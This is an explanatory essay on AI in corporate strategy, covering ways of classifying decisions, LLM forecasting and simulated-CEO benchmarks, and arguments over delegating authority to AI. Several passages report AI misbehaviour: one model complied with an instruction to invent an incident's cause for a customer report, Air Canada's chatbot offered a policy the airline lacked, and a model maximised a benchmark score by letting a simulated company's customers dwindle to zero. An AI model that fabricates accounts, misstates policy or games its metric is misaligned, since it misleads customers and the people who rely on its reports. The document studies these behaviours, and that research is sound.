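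The matrix's example of a strategic decision is how One NZ manages power cuts. When a mobile site loses power, the company's automation detects the failure and adjusts voice and data services to make the battery last longer. Engineers then decide where to send generators. One NZ says an AI tool helps them by identifying which sites are running low on backup power and which are most critical to the network. *Business Models in the AI Era* (Weill, Sebastian and colleagues, 2025) reports that during a major weather event, the company's agents also forecast demand and estimated how soon sites would need generators. The agents did this in minutes, when it would previously have taken hours.

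MIT CISR calls the decision strategic because it involves trade-offs between reliability, customer experience, cost and infrastructure priorities. By most of the other tests, it isn't strategic. Engineers rather than executives make it, and its effects last for hours or days. Much of it can be reversed, because the automation restores normal service when the power returns and a crew can move a generator, although nothing can undo a missed emergency call. The choices at different sites do depend on each other, because a generator sent to one town isn't available for the next. But the choice probably won't guide what the company does next year.

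One NZ also plans to give this decision to AI, with the system creating and assigning generator jobs with "no manual intervention". MIT CISR describes the decision as human-led, yet reports that the company has introduced "progressively more closed-loop automation" across the network agents, meaning software acts on its own readings.

These descriptions are easier to reconcile if we treat power management as two decisions. The strategic decision is how much keeping a hospital connected matters compared with a shopping street, and that priority then guides where generators go in every storm. Applying it to a particular power cut is an operational decision, however urgent. MIT CISR's framework is compatible with this division, because it separates framing a decision from acting on it and assigns the framing of strategic decisions to executives.

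### A price cut and a price promise

Cutting the price of a kettle for a week is an operational decision by nearly every test. Promising to match other shops' prices is a different kind of decision. The British department-store chain John Lewis launched its promise, "Never Knowingly Undersold", in 1925, according to Montano's *Never Knowingly Undersold (Again)*. The chain withdrew it in 2022 and brought it back in September 2024.

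City AM's *John Lewis brings back ‘never knowingly undersold’ pledge in major U-turn* reports that Peter Ruis, the new head of the retail business, began looking at reviving the promise a month into the job, and that about 30,000 prices would change in the week it returned. The Retail Bulletin's *John Lewis brings back Never Knowingly Undersold price promise in new form* explains that AI checks prices at 25 other retailers and that John Lewis matches any that are lower. Which? adds that John Lewis does this even when the other retailers are running offers.

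John Lewis can delegate the price checks to AI because people have already made the choice that guides them, including which retailers to match. It matches Amazon only on technology, so a lower price on Amazon can reduce what John Lewis charges for a television but not for a towel. The price-matching promise is also an example of a strategic decision that was easy enough to reverse. It had set the chain apart from its competitors for most of a century, yet John Lewis dropped it and revived it within about two years.

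A price decision can also be strategic because of its effect on rivals. Leiblein and colleagues summarise a later model by Van den Steen in which decisions about quantity are more strategic than those about price. A chain that opens more shops may discourage a competitor from expanding, whereas a price cut tends to bring the competitor's prices down too. A promise to match competitors' prices might avoid that problem because, as with the two petrol stations, a rival has less reason to undercut a shop that it knows will follow immediately.

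### One refund and a refund policy

A refund policy guides thousands of refunds, so it is more strategic than a decision to refund one cracked kettle, which doesn't guide any of the shop's other choices. Not every policy is highly strategic, though. In the grocery example, the refund policy should itself follow from the decision about what kind of shop to be, so it is less strategic than that decision.

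AI makes it harder to separate a single case from a policy. An agent that accepts a story from one customer will probably accept it from everybody, so a single refund can amount to a new policy. Air Canada's chatbot effectively offered bereaved passengers a policy that the airline didn't have. Mintzberg's reference to precedents is useful here, because you can't tell from the size of one payment how many others will follow.

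### Orders that change what a chain sells

Ordering software can gradually remove a product from a chain's range, though it usually can't add one. Suppose shops keep selling out of fresh fish early in the day. Their sales records then understate demand, so the software orders slightly less each week. If orders fall by 2% a week, they will be down by 65% after a year, and a check for weekly changes of more than 10% would never catch the decline. By then, the chain may have closed some fish counters, moved the trained staff to other work and lost its best supplier, without anybody deciding to stop selling fresh fish.

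Christensen and Donovan (2008) use the term emergent strategy for the cumulative effect of everyday decisions by people such as middle managers and salespeople, who don't usually think of those decisions as strategic when they make them. For example, Intel accepted an order from Busicom, a Japanese calculator company, and that order led to Intel's first commercial microprocessor.

Interdependence over time captures the fish orders, since each order affects the sales record used to decide the next. Van den Steen's definition fits them less well, because no single order guides the rest and he is studying intended plans. Leiblein and colleagues describe a classification by Dan Lovallo and Olivier Sibony that has a category for repeated choices that are strategic although nobody labels them so. Another category is "hyped" decisions, which people call strategic when they aren't. A firm that sorts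 decisions by label could spend its executives' time on a hyped decision while its software changes the product range. Somebody has to compare the whole range with last year's to notice the change, because each night's order will look reasonable.

### The objective of an ordering system

An ordering system needs an objective, such as a target balance between avoiding stockouts and holding less stock. At a company like Alibaba, that objective guides every automated order. But an analyst may choose it in an afternoon, at no immediate cost, and can change it the next day, so the choice doesn't count as strategic when judged by seniority, time horizon, money or reversibility.

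Van den Steen observes that high-level strategic choices often serve as objectives for lower levels of an organisation. A grocery chain's positioning, for example, should guide its ordering objective, which then guides the orders. A discount grocer might accept some empty shelves in the evening to keep waste and prices down, while a full-service grocer would assign a higher cost to running out of stock.

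If the objective is a software vendor's default that nobody has related to the company's positioning, the orders will follow that default. Better forecasts wouldn't correct this, because the system would still aim for the wrong stock level. A full-service grocer whose software puts no value on lost goodwill could keep running out of sandwiches even though the system was working as designed.

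## How well AI makes strategic decisions

By late 2025, the best language models were better than managers and investors at one kind of business forecasting, and by September 2026 a few could make money in a simulated market with many competitors. There is much less evidence that they would make good strategic decisions for a real firm over several years, such as how a grocery chain should position itself.

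### Why strategy is hard to score

Strategic decisions are harder to judge than daily operating ones. A shop knows by closing time whether it ordered too many sandwiches, but a chain that becomes a full-service grocer may wait years to find out whether that was wise, and it never learns what it would have earned as a discounter. If a rival copies the new format and the chain's profits fall, the plan may have been a mistake, or it may still have been better than doing nothing.

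Firms also make too few strategic decisions to measure anyone's skill. Suppose a good strategist chooses correctly 60% of the time and an ordinary one 50%. Over 100 decisions, each strategist's success rate would have a standard error of about five percentage points from luck alone, so the 10-point gap between them is only twice the standard error. A firm that makes two big decisions a year would need 50 years to collect that much evidence.

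Researchers get round these problems in several ways, each with a drawback. Asking investors to score a plan is quick but measures only their opinion. Forecasts of events a few weeks away can be checked against what happened, but strategy usually takes longer to show results. A simulation can replay the same years with a different decision maker and with rivals who react, but its designers have to invent the market. Field trials measure real profits, but they have mostly involved small businesses and lasted months.

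Another problem with testing a language model on past cases is that its training data may include their outcomes. *PHBench* (2026) tests how well models predict which products launched on the website Product Hunt will lead to a Series A, usually a startup's first large funding round. To stop a model from recognising a famous company, it provides only 11 anonymised facts about each launch, with votes rounded to the nearest ten and the date given as a quarter of the year. Testing models on ventures whose outcomes nobody knows yet is safer.

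### Writing and judging business plans

In *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making*, Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim (2024) tested whether GPT-3.5 could write a strategy. They took ten applications to a European startup accelerator, five of them successful. They gave the model only each startup's description of the problem it wanted to solve, and the model wrote the solution, the market analysis and the plan for reaching customers. In February 2024, 250 people with investing experience scored a random mix of originals and AI versions without knowing which were AI-written. These evaluators rated the AI plans 0.14 standard deviations higher than the originals and were five percentage points more likely to recommend them for the accelerator.

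The advantage came entirely from startups that the accelerator had rejected. For those, the AI plans scored 0.29 standard deviations higher than the originals, while for accepted startups there was no difference. The researchers had corrected the originals' spelling and grammar, so those errors don't explain the gap. But the investors were judging written plans, and a model could be better at writing plans that investors like than at finding a business that works.

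The same researchers had GPT-3.5 score 138 plans from a business-school competition. Its scores correlated at 0.52 with those of the judges, who were venture capitalists and other investors. In 2025 Anil Doshi and three colleagues published two similar studies, each with 60 business models. Single evaluations by language models were often inconsistent and biased, but rankings that combined many evaluations tended to resemble those of human experts. A firm that asks a model to choose between two strategies may therefore get a different answer if it asks again.

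Resembling an expert is only useful if the expert is right, which these studies couldn't check.

### Forecasting which ventures succeed

*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) compared forecasts by people and AI models with actual results. The forecasts covered 30 American technology projects that were still raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter and had launched after the models' training data ended. Forecasters read an anonymous 500-word summary of each project. Each model saw every pair of projects twice, once in each order, and picked the one it expected to raise more. The projects were then ranked by how often the model picked them. The researchers registered all the forecasts in advance, between 31 October and 2 November 2025.

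Each of 346 managers judged three of the same pairs. Three investors with MBA training ranked all 30 projects on paper and on camera, without any technology.

| Forecaster | Correlation with the final ranking | Pairs in the right order | Share of the top five projects' money captured by its own top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.74 | 79% | More than 83% |
| Best investor | 0.45 | 67% | 50% |
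| Managers combined | 0.19 | 56% | 85% |
| Worst investor | 0.04 | 52% | Under 50% |

All the GPT-5 models except the smallest were close behind Gemini, while Anthropic's Claude models were among the weakest. With only 30 projects, the gap between Gemini and the best investor was not quite statistically significant (*p* = 0.063). On a second set of 26 projects, correlations were slightly lower and several of the same models were near the top, but no people took part.

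The managers' overall ranking was barely better than chance, but they identified the big winners as well as most of the good models did. One project raised about $482,000, more than a third of the total, so the last column depends heavily on who identified it. An investor cares far more about finding that project than about ordering the failures correctly. The managers' ranking also barely counts as a crowd forecast, because on average only about 2.4 people judged each pair.

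Averaging the best investor's ranking with Gemini's gave a correlation of 0.67, lower than Gemini's ranking alone. This is consistent with the experiments in which adding a person made decisions worse when the AI was better than the person.

Csaszar and colleagues accept that their task suited pattern-finding. It used standard summaries, gave results within weeks and had no rivals who reacted. It also tested only prediction, so nobody had to decide how much money to risk or what to do if the forecast was wrong.

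AI seems to do worse at judging founders. *From Stochastic Answers to Verifiable Reasoning* (2026) reports GPT-5's results on VCBench, a set of 4,500 anonymised founder profiles. When GPT-5 predicted success, it was right 59.0% of the time, but its F0.5 score, which also accounts for the successes it missed, was only 16.2%. Together, these figures imply that it found about 4% of the successful founders, so a fund relying on it could make a few good investments but miss nearly every company it wanted.

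### Running a simulated company

In 2024 Hamza Mudassir and colleagues at the University of Cambridge had 344 people, including students and executives from a South Asian bank, run a car company in a simulation of the American market. Players had to raise the company's value without being dismissed by a virtual board. GPT-4o beat the best human players on most measures, such as designing cars that sold well and controlling costs. Yet the board dismissed it sooner than it dismissed the best students, who kept more room to adapt. GPT-4o had optimised for growth and profit in ordinary conditions and coped badly with shocks such as the collapse in demand during the pandemic.

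Newer simulations last longer and test newer models. *CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) had 16 models each run a fictional software company for 500 days, starting with $1 million and no customers. The model sets prices, buys advertising, funds research and negotiates with large customers. It can't see how satisfied customers are and has to infer that from cancellations and complaints. Each model had three attempts.

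Claude Fable 5 did best, finishing one run with $12.6 million, but it went bankrupt in another. GPT-5.6 Sol made $11.3 million once and went bankrupt twice. Claude Opus 4.8 was the only other model to finish any run with more money than it started with. Qwen 3.7 Max never went bankrupt, but it lost most of its money in every run, finishing with $365,000 at best. A real firm gets only one run, so its owners might reasonably refuse to rely on a model with a one-in-three chance of bankruptcy.

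A simple rule with no AI beat all the models, with $15.8 million. It kept prices fixed, concentrated on a few groups of customers and adjusted capacity to recent use. That is close to a strategy in Van den Steen's sense, since the choice of customers guided the spending. The comparison favors the rule, though, because Chen and colleagues picked the best version after trying many in the same simulation. The models had no trial runs, and a real firm can't do them in its market either.

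The scoring also rewards running down the business, which would worry most owners, because only cash on day 500 counts. In its best run, GPT-5.6 Sol let its customer base shrink to zero by day 420 and still finished with $11.3 million. That run would have ranked lower if the score had included the company's future value.

*CEO Arena* (Yan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) accounts for both rivals' reactions and what would have happened under different decisions. Eight companies, each with $500,000 and run by a different model, compete for the same customers for 500 days. The researchers then rerun the market with a fixed rule in place of one model, while the other models keep running their companies and can respond to the change. The difference between the runs estimates the replaced model's effect on its own company and its rivals.

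| Decision maker | Average gain or loss | Effect on the seven rivals combined, compared with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | +$117,000 | +$350,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +$98,000 | −$221,000 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | +$8,000 | +$134,000 |
| Fixed rule | −$47,000 | |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −$115,000 | −$98,000 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −$120,000 | +$109,000 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | −$159,000 | −$518,000 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −$314,000 | −$131,000 |
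| Doubao Seed 1.8 | −$435,000 | −$180,000 |

GPT-6 Astra never went bankrupt in 24 company runs. It repeatedly cut unused stock and capacity. GPT-5.6 Sol spent heavily on marketing and capacity to win sales, then shrank when demand weakened. Rivals lost revenue when they faced Astra, but their spending fell by more. Sol took more customers from its rivals than Astra did.

Five of the eight models did worse than the fixed rule, although some of the five were small or cheap, and Claude Fable 5 wasn't in the contest. Yan and colleagues ran each line-up with only three versions of the economy, so most of the effects of one model on another are uncertain. The results for the two best models are clearer, since both made money on average in every repeat. A general-purpose model can therefore run a simulated firm at a profit against competitors. Few models made a profit in CEO-Bench, even though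 the competition there was milder.

### Good analysis and good choices

The best models in CEO-Bench wrote code to estimate which customers would leave and how much cash would remain under several scenarios. Early in the runs, their four-week cash forecasts were much more accurate than those of the weakest models. They still finished behind a rule that made no forecasts, so their analysis didn't by itself produce the best choice of customers or prices.

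*Seeing Is Not Deciding* (2026) used a test called C-SuiteBench to compare how nine models made executive decisions with and without visual business information. Each of three kinds of visual information improved performance on its own. When the models had all three together, every model became better at forecasting risks but worse at allocating limited resources. A chief executive who judged such a system by its risk forecasts could easily trust its budget decisions too much.

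In *Can LLMs Be CEOs?*, Dai, Peng and colleagues (2026) gave five mostly small models conflicting advice from four executives and asked them to move capital between a company's divisions. The models usually produced budgets that obeyed the rules. Their most common failure was moving too little money, which happened in 21 of 65 attempts. In one case, a growing division's market had suddenly shrunk by 35%. Claude 3.5 Haiku moved 3% of the capital and scored 35 out of 100, while Qwen-Plus moved 22% and scored 88.

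The researchers decided in advance how bold each plan should be, so the scores measure agreement with the researchers, not what the companies would have earned. The study is also weak evidence about current models, because it tested Claude 3.5 Haiku, which dates from 2024.

### Advice to real managers

The best evidence from real firms comes from a trial in Kenya. Nicholas Otis and colleagues randomly gave some of 640 small-business owners an AI mentor that ran on GPT-4 and answered questions over WhatsApp, and gave the others a standard business guide. Over five months, the mentor had no detectable effect on average revenue or profit. But businesses that had been doing well before the trial gained about 15%, and those doing badly lost about 8%.

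This is the opposite of the result for the accelerator plans, where AI helped the weakest most. A model can turn a poor application into a respectable one by itself, but a shopkeeper has to choose which advice to follow and carry it out. An early version of the Kenyan paper suggested that the weaker businesses also asked about harder problems. Five months is long enough to see the effect of a price cut or some advertising, but probably not the effect of switching to a different kind of business.

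AI can also mislead executives. In a study published in 2025, José Parra-Moyano, Patrick Reinmoeller and Karl Schmedders showed more than 300 managers and executives the recent share price of the chipmaker Nvidia and asked them to forecast it a month ahead. Half then discussed their forecasts with one another, and the rest consulted ChatGPT. Those who used ChatGPT became more optimistic and more confident, and their revised forecasts were worse than those of the people who had talked to colleagues. This was a narrow test, because it used a single share that had been rising fast. Colleagues may have raised doubts that ChatGPT didn't. Participants in the Wharton experiments also felt surer after consulting a chatbot, even though it was often wrong.

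### Flattery and unclear instructions

A useful adviser would point out any mistake in a manager's question. Ozturk Birim and colleagues gave three flawed instructions to four models from late 2025. In one, management had defined "broad market adoption" of a product meant to relieve loneliness worldwide as 100 users in the first month. Claude 4.5 Sonnet objected, while GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek 3.2 planned around that target without comment.

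The second instruction was impossible because it required moving half of a product's customers from bottles to tubes without selling any fewer bottles. Claude and Gemini refused to go on without clarification, GPT-5.1 noticed the problem but tried to work around it, and DeepSeek complied. The third instruction was to invent the cause of an incident for a customer report, and again only DeepSeek complied, while the others refused. Each kind of flaw was tested with only one scenario, so the results can't reliably rank the models. They do suggest that a model may catch a lie or an arithmetical error and still accept a silly goal, which is the kind of mistake a strategy is most likely to contain.

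The researchers also tested whether models detect unclear instructions. They wrote 30 business scenarios, each with three of four types of ambiguity. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified 95.6% of the ambiguities and DeepSeek 83.3%. The models were told that each scenario contained exactly three types, which made the test easier, since picking three of the four at random would score 75% on average.

When human experts answered the models' questions and cleared up the ambiguities, Gemini's score for following the firm's constraints rose from 3.15 to 4.53 on a five-point scale. Its advice had seemed just as practical before the clarifications, so a manager can't tell from a plan's confident tone whether it is based on facts or on guesses about the firm's goals.

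### Values built into the model

An AI model that never changes its advice when managers push back can also be a problem. *Behavioural feasible set* (Park, 2026) studied how far a firm can change a model's recommendation by explaining the firm's circumstances. The limits come largely from alignment training, which developers use to instil values such as safety and honesty.

Park wrote 20 business dilemmas, each with a cautious option in line with those values and a riskier one that served some other business aim. In one, contamination at a food factory is below the legal limit but rising, and the firm can keep producing while monitoring it, or stop production to find the source. Park gave each model every dilemma 50 times, first neutrally and then with pressure from shareholders, a financial crisis or competitors. A reversal means a model went from usually choosing the cautious option to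 usually choosing the riskier one.

| Model | Dilemmas in which it usually chose caution | Reversals under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B before alignment training | 10 of 20 | 67% |
| Llama 3.1 8B after alignment training | 19 of 20 | 8.8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 20 of 20 | 25% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 of 20 | 1.7% |

The two Llama models share the same architecture, so the difference between them is good evidence that training caused the rigidity. Park also calculates how far a model's behaviour would have to shift. If it chooses caution with probability *p*, getting it to an even split requires a change of at least

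½ ln[1/(4*p*(1 − *p*))],

measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how different two sets of probabilities are. The result is 0.51 when *p* is 90% and 1.61 when it is 99%. A firm can estimate *p* by repeating a question, which gives it some warning of where a model is unlikely to budge. It still has to try, because the formula doesn't reveal how large a shift the training allows.

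Some of this rigidity is desirable. GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 never reversed on physical safety or honesty, and a firm that wants to hide contamination shouldn't get help. Rigidity is more clearly a problem where the firm has a legitimate choice. When Park asked the Llama models to rank five groups in decisions such as cost cuts and dividends, shareholders came first 69% of the time before alignment training and 28% after it. The share of decisions that put customers first rose from 8% to 42%. Neither ranking is neutral, and a firm may buy a model without knowing that it favors one of them.

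These tests put short questions to small models, with only a sentence or two of pressure. A detailed account of the firm's position might move a model further. But the results give a new reason to be careful about the objective in an AI system. Somebody can find and change the vendor's default cost of waste in an ordering system, but a language model's preference for customers over shareholders is spread through its training, and the firm may notice it only by testing for it.

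### If every firm asks the same model

A strategy often works because competitors are doing something else. Romasanta, Thomas and Levina (2026), in *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got "Trendslop" in Return*, put seven common business dilemmas to models including ChatGPT and Claude. Whatever the company's circumstances, the models mostly favored differentiation over competing as a commodity, using AI to assist workers over replacing them, and the long term over the short term. McBride (2026) suggests a likely explanation in *Mean Articulation Machines*. A language model's output depends on how often similar text appeared in its training data. Business writing often praises differentiation.

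In an invented example, a town's 12 cafés can share $900,000 a year in profit from customers who want something distinctive and $300,000 from those who want cheap coffee. If nine cafés are distinctive and three are cheap, each earns $100,000. If all 12 owners take the same advice to be distinctive, each earns $75,000 and nobody sells cheap coffee. The first owner to ignore the advice and sell it could earn $300,000. Each owner's plan may be well argued, and nobody could find the problem by reading just one of them.

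Firms that use different products from the same developer may still make similar decisions. In the Kickstarter study, rankings by most of the GPT-5 models correlated with one another at 0.80 to 0.97, while the human experts agreed much less. Venture funds that all used GPT-5 would tend to back the same projects and miss the same ones. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) points out that such similarity can help when everyone gains from making the same choice. Firms picking a common technical standard, for example, might agree on one faster. Similarity does harm when firms gain by making different choices.

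Whether real strategies are converging is much less certain. Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, compared programs submitted to contests on the data-science site Kaggle from 2019 to mid-2026. The wording of the code became more alike, but there was no sign that contestants' approaches did. Contestants know their rivals have the same tools and can win only by doing better, so they have a reason to look for a different approach. Firms have the same reason, so their strategy documents may start to sound alike well before their strategies converge. People also followed business fashions long before AI, and Fortune (2026) suggests that AI advice may be a new form of this old problem. However, AI can spread fashionable advice much faster, because a popular model can give it to thousands of competing firms in a morning, while a consultant advises one client at a time.

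## Whether executives should give AI strategic authority

Executives have good reasons to keep the formal right to set strategy. AI has little record of setting strategy well for real firms, and company law usually puts people in charge. But executives can keep that right and still lose control of the strategy if they approve AI proposals without properly reviewing them, like the store manager who approved 300 orders in ten minutes.

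### How executives lose control without giving it up

Suppose a grocery chain asks an AI system for ideas for growth. The system generates 200 plans, ranks them and shows the board its top three. The directors can choose among those three, but the system has already rejected the other 197. If it ranked plans for village shops low because there was little data on them, the board may never discuss them.

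In *Is Strategic Decision-Making Still Human?*, Okeke and Abel (2026) review 62 publications and find that power lies in this early filtering as well as in the final choice. EQT, a Swedish private-equity firm, uses AI to scan investment proposals and has found a tenth of its holdings entirely through AI, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Human Factor in AI-Based Decision-Making*. EQT's staff may examine each of those companies closely, but they are unlikely to examine one that the system screened out.

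Checking the AI's work also takes time and skill, and a firm that relies on AI may gradually have less of both. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe "anticipatory disinvestment", in which firms stop developing people's abilities in work that they expect to automate. A chain that stops hiring junior planners saves money immediately, but ten years later it has few senior planners who could tell the board what is wrong with a plan.

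Staff can turn a recommendation into a strategy before anyone approves it. In Van den Steen's theory, managers match their choices to whatever they expect the firm to stick to. If the board has accepted the AI's last ten plans, managers will expect it to accept the next one and will start preparing for it. In the earlier grocery example, staffing and refunds each add $2 million a year if they match the chain's positioning. If both managers have already prepared for full service and the board decides to run a discounter, the chain loses that $4 million a year until the managers change course.

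A company can then end up keeping an AI system that performs badly because it would cost too much to go back to human planners. Suppose the chain closed its planning department and would have to spend $6 million to rebuild it. Over five years, rebuilding is worthwhile only if human planners would earn the chain at least $1.2 million a year more than the AI does. The board could therefore sensibly keep an AI that earns $1 million a year less than the people it replaced would.

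### Same advice, different executives

How much control an executive loses to AI depends partly on how that executive makes decisions. The MIT Sloan article reports a study in which researchers asked 140 senior American executives whether to invest in a new technology that could open up business opportunities. All were told that an AI system had recommended the investment, then asked how likely they were to invest and how much they would commit. Some were willing to invest up to 18% more than others, depending on how they usually made decisions.

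The researchers sorted the executives into three groups. "Skeptics" wanted to understand the analysis in detail and control the decision themselves. "Interactors" treated the AI's advice as one input among several. "Delegators" largely let the AI decide, partly because they could blame it if the investment failed. Executives who normally put off decisions were happy to delegate, while the more analytical ones were reluctant to give up their autonomy.

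All 140 executives had the same formal authority, so a rule that "the executive decides" would have left the AI with a lot of influence over some executives' decisions and almost none over others'. The study can't show who decided best, because the investment was hypothetical and had no outcome. Skeptics may have ignored good advice, and the researchers warn that such executives can overrate their own judgment.

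### Arguments for advice only

MIT Sloan Management Review recommends that firms treat AI as an extra member of the team and make clear that the executive keeps final authority. In MIT CISR's matrix, people lead strategic decisions while AI analyses the options. The best argument for this position is that a firm can get most of the benefit of AI's analysis without giving up the right to reject it. Gans points out that executives can use AI to investigate many more options at low cost. Cheap analysis is therefore not in itself a reason to hand over the decision.

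An AI adviser also has no department to defend. Marc Benioff, who runs the software company Salesforce, has said that bringing its AI system, Einstein, into executive meetings reduced bias and office politics. This is weak evidence because he was describing his own company's product. But the idea is plausible, since a sales director may find it harder to exaggerate a weak region's prospects when everyone in the meeting can see the forecast.

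This position's weakness is that it settles only who has the formal right to decide. An executive who accepts all of the AI's recommendations still complies with it fully.

### Arguments for authority that grows with a record

In an article for managers, Gans proposes that firms divide authority by type of decision and revise the division as evidence builds up. A global retailer might follow AI on how much stock to hold in each shop and leave people to decide whether its brand suits a new country. He suggests letting AI choose among several proven supply-chain technologies unless a person vetoes its choice.

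One advantage of this position is that it does not require guessing how good AI will become. A firm that permanently bans AI authority could fall behind as the models improve, and a firm that hands over everything at once could find out too late that its model was poor. A firm that adjusts the AI's authority based on its results can correct either mistake.

Delegating decisions to AI works best where results arrive quickly. A stock-ordering system can build up a long record of results in a month, while a system that recommends what kind of shop to run may get one result in five years.

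### Sam Altman on an AI chief executive

The best-known advocate of AI running whole firms is Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. In a 2025 episode of Conversations with Tyler, *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, he told the economist Tyler Cowen that he would be ashamed if OpenAI were not the first big company with an AI chief executive. When Cowen suggested that AI might run only parts of the company, Altman replied, "No, the whole thing." He expected AI to run most of a significant division within a few years. He has since retreated somewhat from this position.

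Altman's main argument was that an AI would someday "clearly" do his job much better than he does. He imagined keeping the public side of the role while the AI worked out what to do. Angelo (2026) reports that Altman told a summit in New Delhi in February 2026 that superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) would eventually run a major company better than any executive could.

By mid-2026 Altman was saying that people "don't really want an AI CEO", according to The Next Web's *Eight months ago Altman wanted an AI CEO*. He said the world wants to know about the person responsible for a company's decisions. He had already told Cowen that society might take much longer to get comfortable with an AI chief executive than AI would take to make good decisions, so this was less of a reversal than the article claims. He retreated more clearly when he admitted that AIs "really deeply struggle"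 with a kind of judgment that people are very good at. Altman sells AI, so he may gain from making bold predictions when he is raising money and from offering reassurance when the public is worried.

Gans adds two arguments that don't require AI to have better judgment than people. A human chief executive can't meet every regional manager at once, so the strategy passes down through layers of staff who may distort it. An AI could explain its reasoning to all of them at once. Rivals and employees might also believe that an AI will stick to a plan, which would make the plan a better guide for their own choices. But an AI that sticks to a plan after the market has changed would be a liability, and a developer's update might cause it to abandon the plan.

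### When AI needs formal authority

Gans finds that giving AI formal authority is least useful where its analysis is most convincing. If managers already follow its good advice, letting it overrule them adds little.

The simplest part of his model shows why. Let *ν*ₐ be the chance that the AI's choice is right and *ν*ₘ the chance that the manager's is. If the AI has the final say, the firm is right with probability *ν*ₐ. If the AI only advises, and the manager follows it with probability *ρ*, the firm is right with probability *ρν*ₐ + (1 − *ρ*)*ν*ₘ. Giving the AI the final say therefore improves the firm's chances by

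(1 − *ρ*)(*ν*ₐ − *ν*ₘ).

The gain is small if the AI is only slightly better than the manager or if the manager nearly always follows its advice. The table applies the formula to invented figures for a retailer.

| Decision | Manager right | AI right | Manager follows AI | Gain if AI has the final say |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repositioning the brand | 60% | 62% | 30% | 1.4 points |
| Choosing warehouse technology | 60% | 75% | 50% | 7.5 points |
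| Setting stock levels | 60% | 90% | 95% | 1.5 points |

Giving the AI authority helps most with the decision about warehouse technology, where it has enough data to be useful but not enough to persuade everybody. Gans suggests that AI might have formal control over such decisions, with human oversight. If the AI were right about the brand only 50% of the time, giving it the final say would lower the firm's chances by seven percentage points.

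The result is about how much formal authority the AI needs, but an AI that needs little can still have a lot of power. In the stock example, managers follow the AI's advice 95% of the time, so it has nearly all the real authority without any formal authority.

Gans also assumes that managers trust the AI more where it has better data. The evidence on overrides gives some reason to doubt this, since shop managers in one experiment followed ordering software most when its advice was least precise. Suppose managers would be right about branding 60% of the time on their own, but they follow the AI 95% of the time although it is right only half the time. The firm would then be right 50.5% of the time. A board that looked only at formal rights would miss the problem, because nobody would have granted the AI any authority.

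Gans's model assumes an AI that is good with data and a human who is good at intuition, a contrast he calls a caricature. The Kickstarter forecasts fit this assumption poorly, because the best AI models beat managers at ranking new ventures, the kind of unfamiliar case where people are supposed to have the advantage.

Gans's advice on how authority should change also contains a tension. He suggests that a firm might give a new AI formal control so that people can see how well it performs, then move it to an advisory role once they trust it. He also describes firms that start with close oversight and delegate more as trust grows. For strategy, close oversight is the safer start, because a firm can test an AI's advice without acting on it. It can have the AI record a recommendation before each big decision and later check its predictions against what happened, though the firm won't learn what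 the rejected plan would have earned.

### A delegation weight that moves with the evidence

Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, proposes a way to adjust authority continuously. The firm combines the AI's recommendation with one from a reference process, meaning a method it has already validated independently:

action = *α* × AI recommendation + (1 − *α*) × reference recommendation.

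The delegation weight *α* runs from 0, where the firm ignores the AI, to 1, where it does whatever the AI recommends. If the AI recommends that a retail chain spend $10 million on new shops and the chain's usual planning method gives $4 million, the chain spends $5.5 million at a weight of 0.25.

The weight falls as a risk score rises. Dixon calculates the score as

*H*(1 + *D*)*C*,

where *H* measures how uncertain the firm is about conditions, *D* how sharply its beliefs have just changed, and *C* the loss it expects. If a chain thought last month that its market was 90% likely to grow and now thinks the chances are even, *D* is about 0.51. The score is then half as high again as it would be if the chain had thought the chances were even all along. The score has one odd property. If the firm becomes certain that conditions are terrible, *H* falls to zero and so does the score, although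 a separate penalty for operational risk may still hold the AI back.

When Dixon varied only the confidence that the AI reported, the weight stayed the same. His method guarantees that result, because reported confidence doesn't by itself enter the calculation of what a choice is worth. The design is still sensible, because people readily accept confident wrong answers.

Dixon tested the method on simulated investment portfolios, with 500 runs for each kind of AI.

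| Quality of the AI | Yearly growth, reference process alone | AI alone | Adjusted weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 2.0% | −0.4% | 1.3% |
| Fragile | 5.3% | −2.5% | 5.6% |
| Improving | 4.1% | 7.5% | 5.0% |
| Perfect | 4.7% | 8.9% | 6.1% |

With the fragile AI, the adjusted weight limited the average worst fall in the portfolio's value to 12.5%, compared with 34.8% when the AI acted alone. But with a perfect AI, it reduced the portfolio's growth by 2.8 percentage points a year.

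Dixon also compared the method with five simpler rules. The method ranked first in three of four conditions, but the score used for the ranking measured much the same things the method is designed to maximise. On risk-adjusted investment performance, its average rank was no better than that of a rule based on the AI's stated confidence.

A strategy is harder to adjust this way than a portfolio. An investor can put a quarter of the money where the AI suggests, but a grocer can't be one-quarter full-service, and a compromise between two coherent plans may lose the fit between choices that made either plan valuable. Adjusting the weight also requires frequent results. A chain could use it to decide how much to spend on new shops each year, but it would be little help in deciding what kind of shops to open.

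### Testing the case against a handover

Critics of giving AI strategic authority can object that nobody can hold an AI to account, because it can't pay damages, lose its savings or go to prison. However, the firm can pay for the harm, as Air Canada did, and human chief executives often leave failed companies with their wealth intact. The objection is more serious inside the firm. Making a director answer for decisions she has no time to check gives the firm someone to blame but doesn't improve the decisions. Okeke and Abel cite research in which human oversight of algorithms became largely symbolic. A firm can partly meet the objection by naming a person who sets the system's limits and can stop it, and by judging her on how well she does that.

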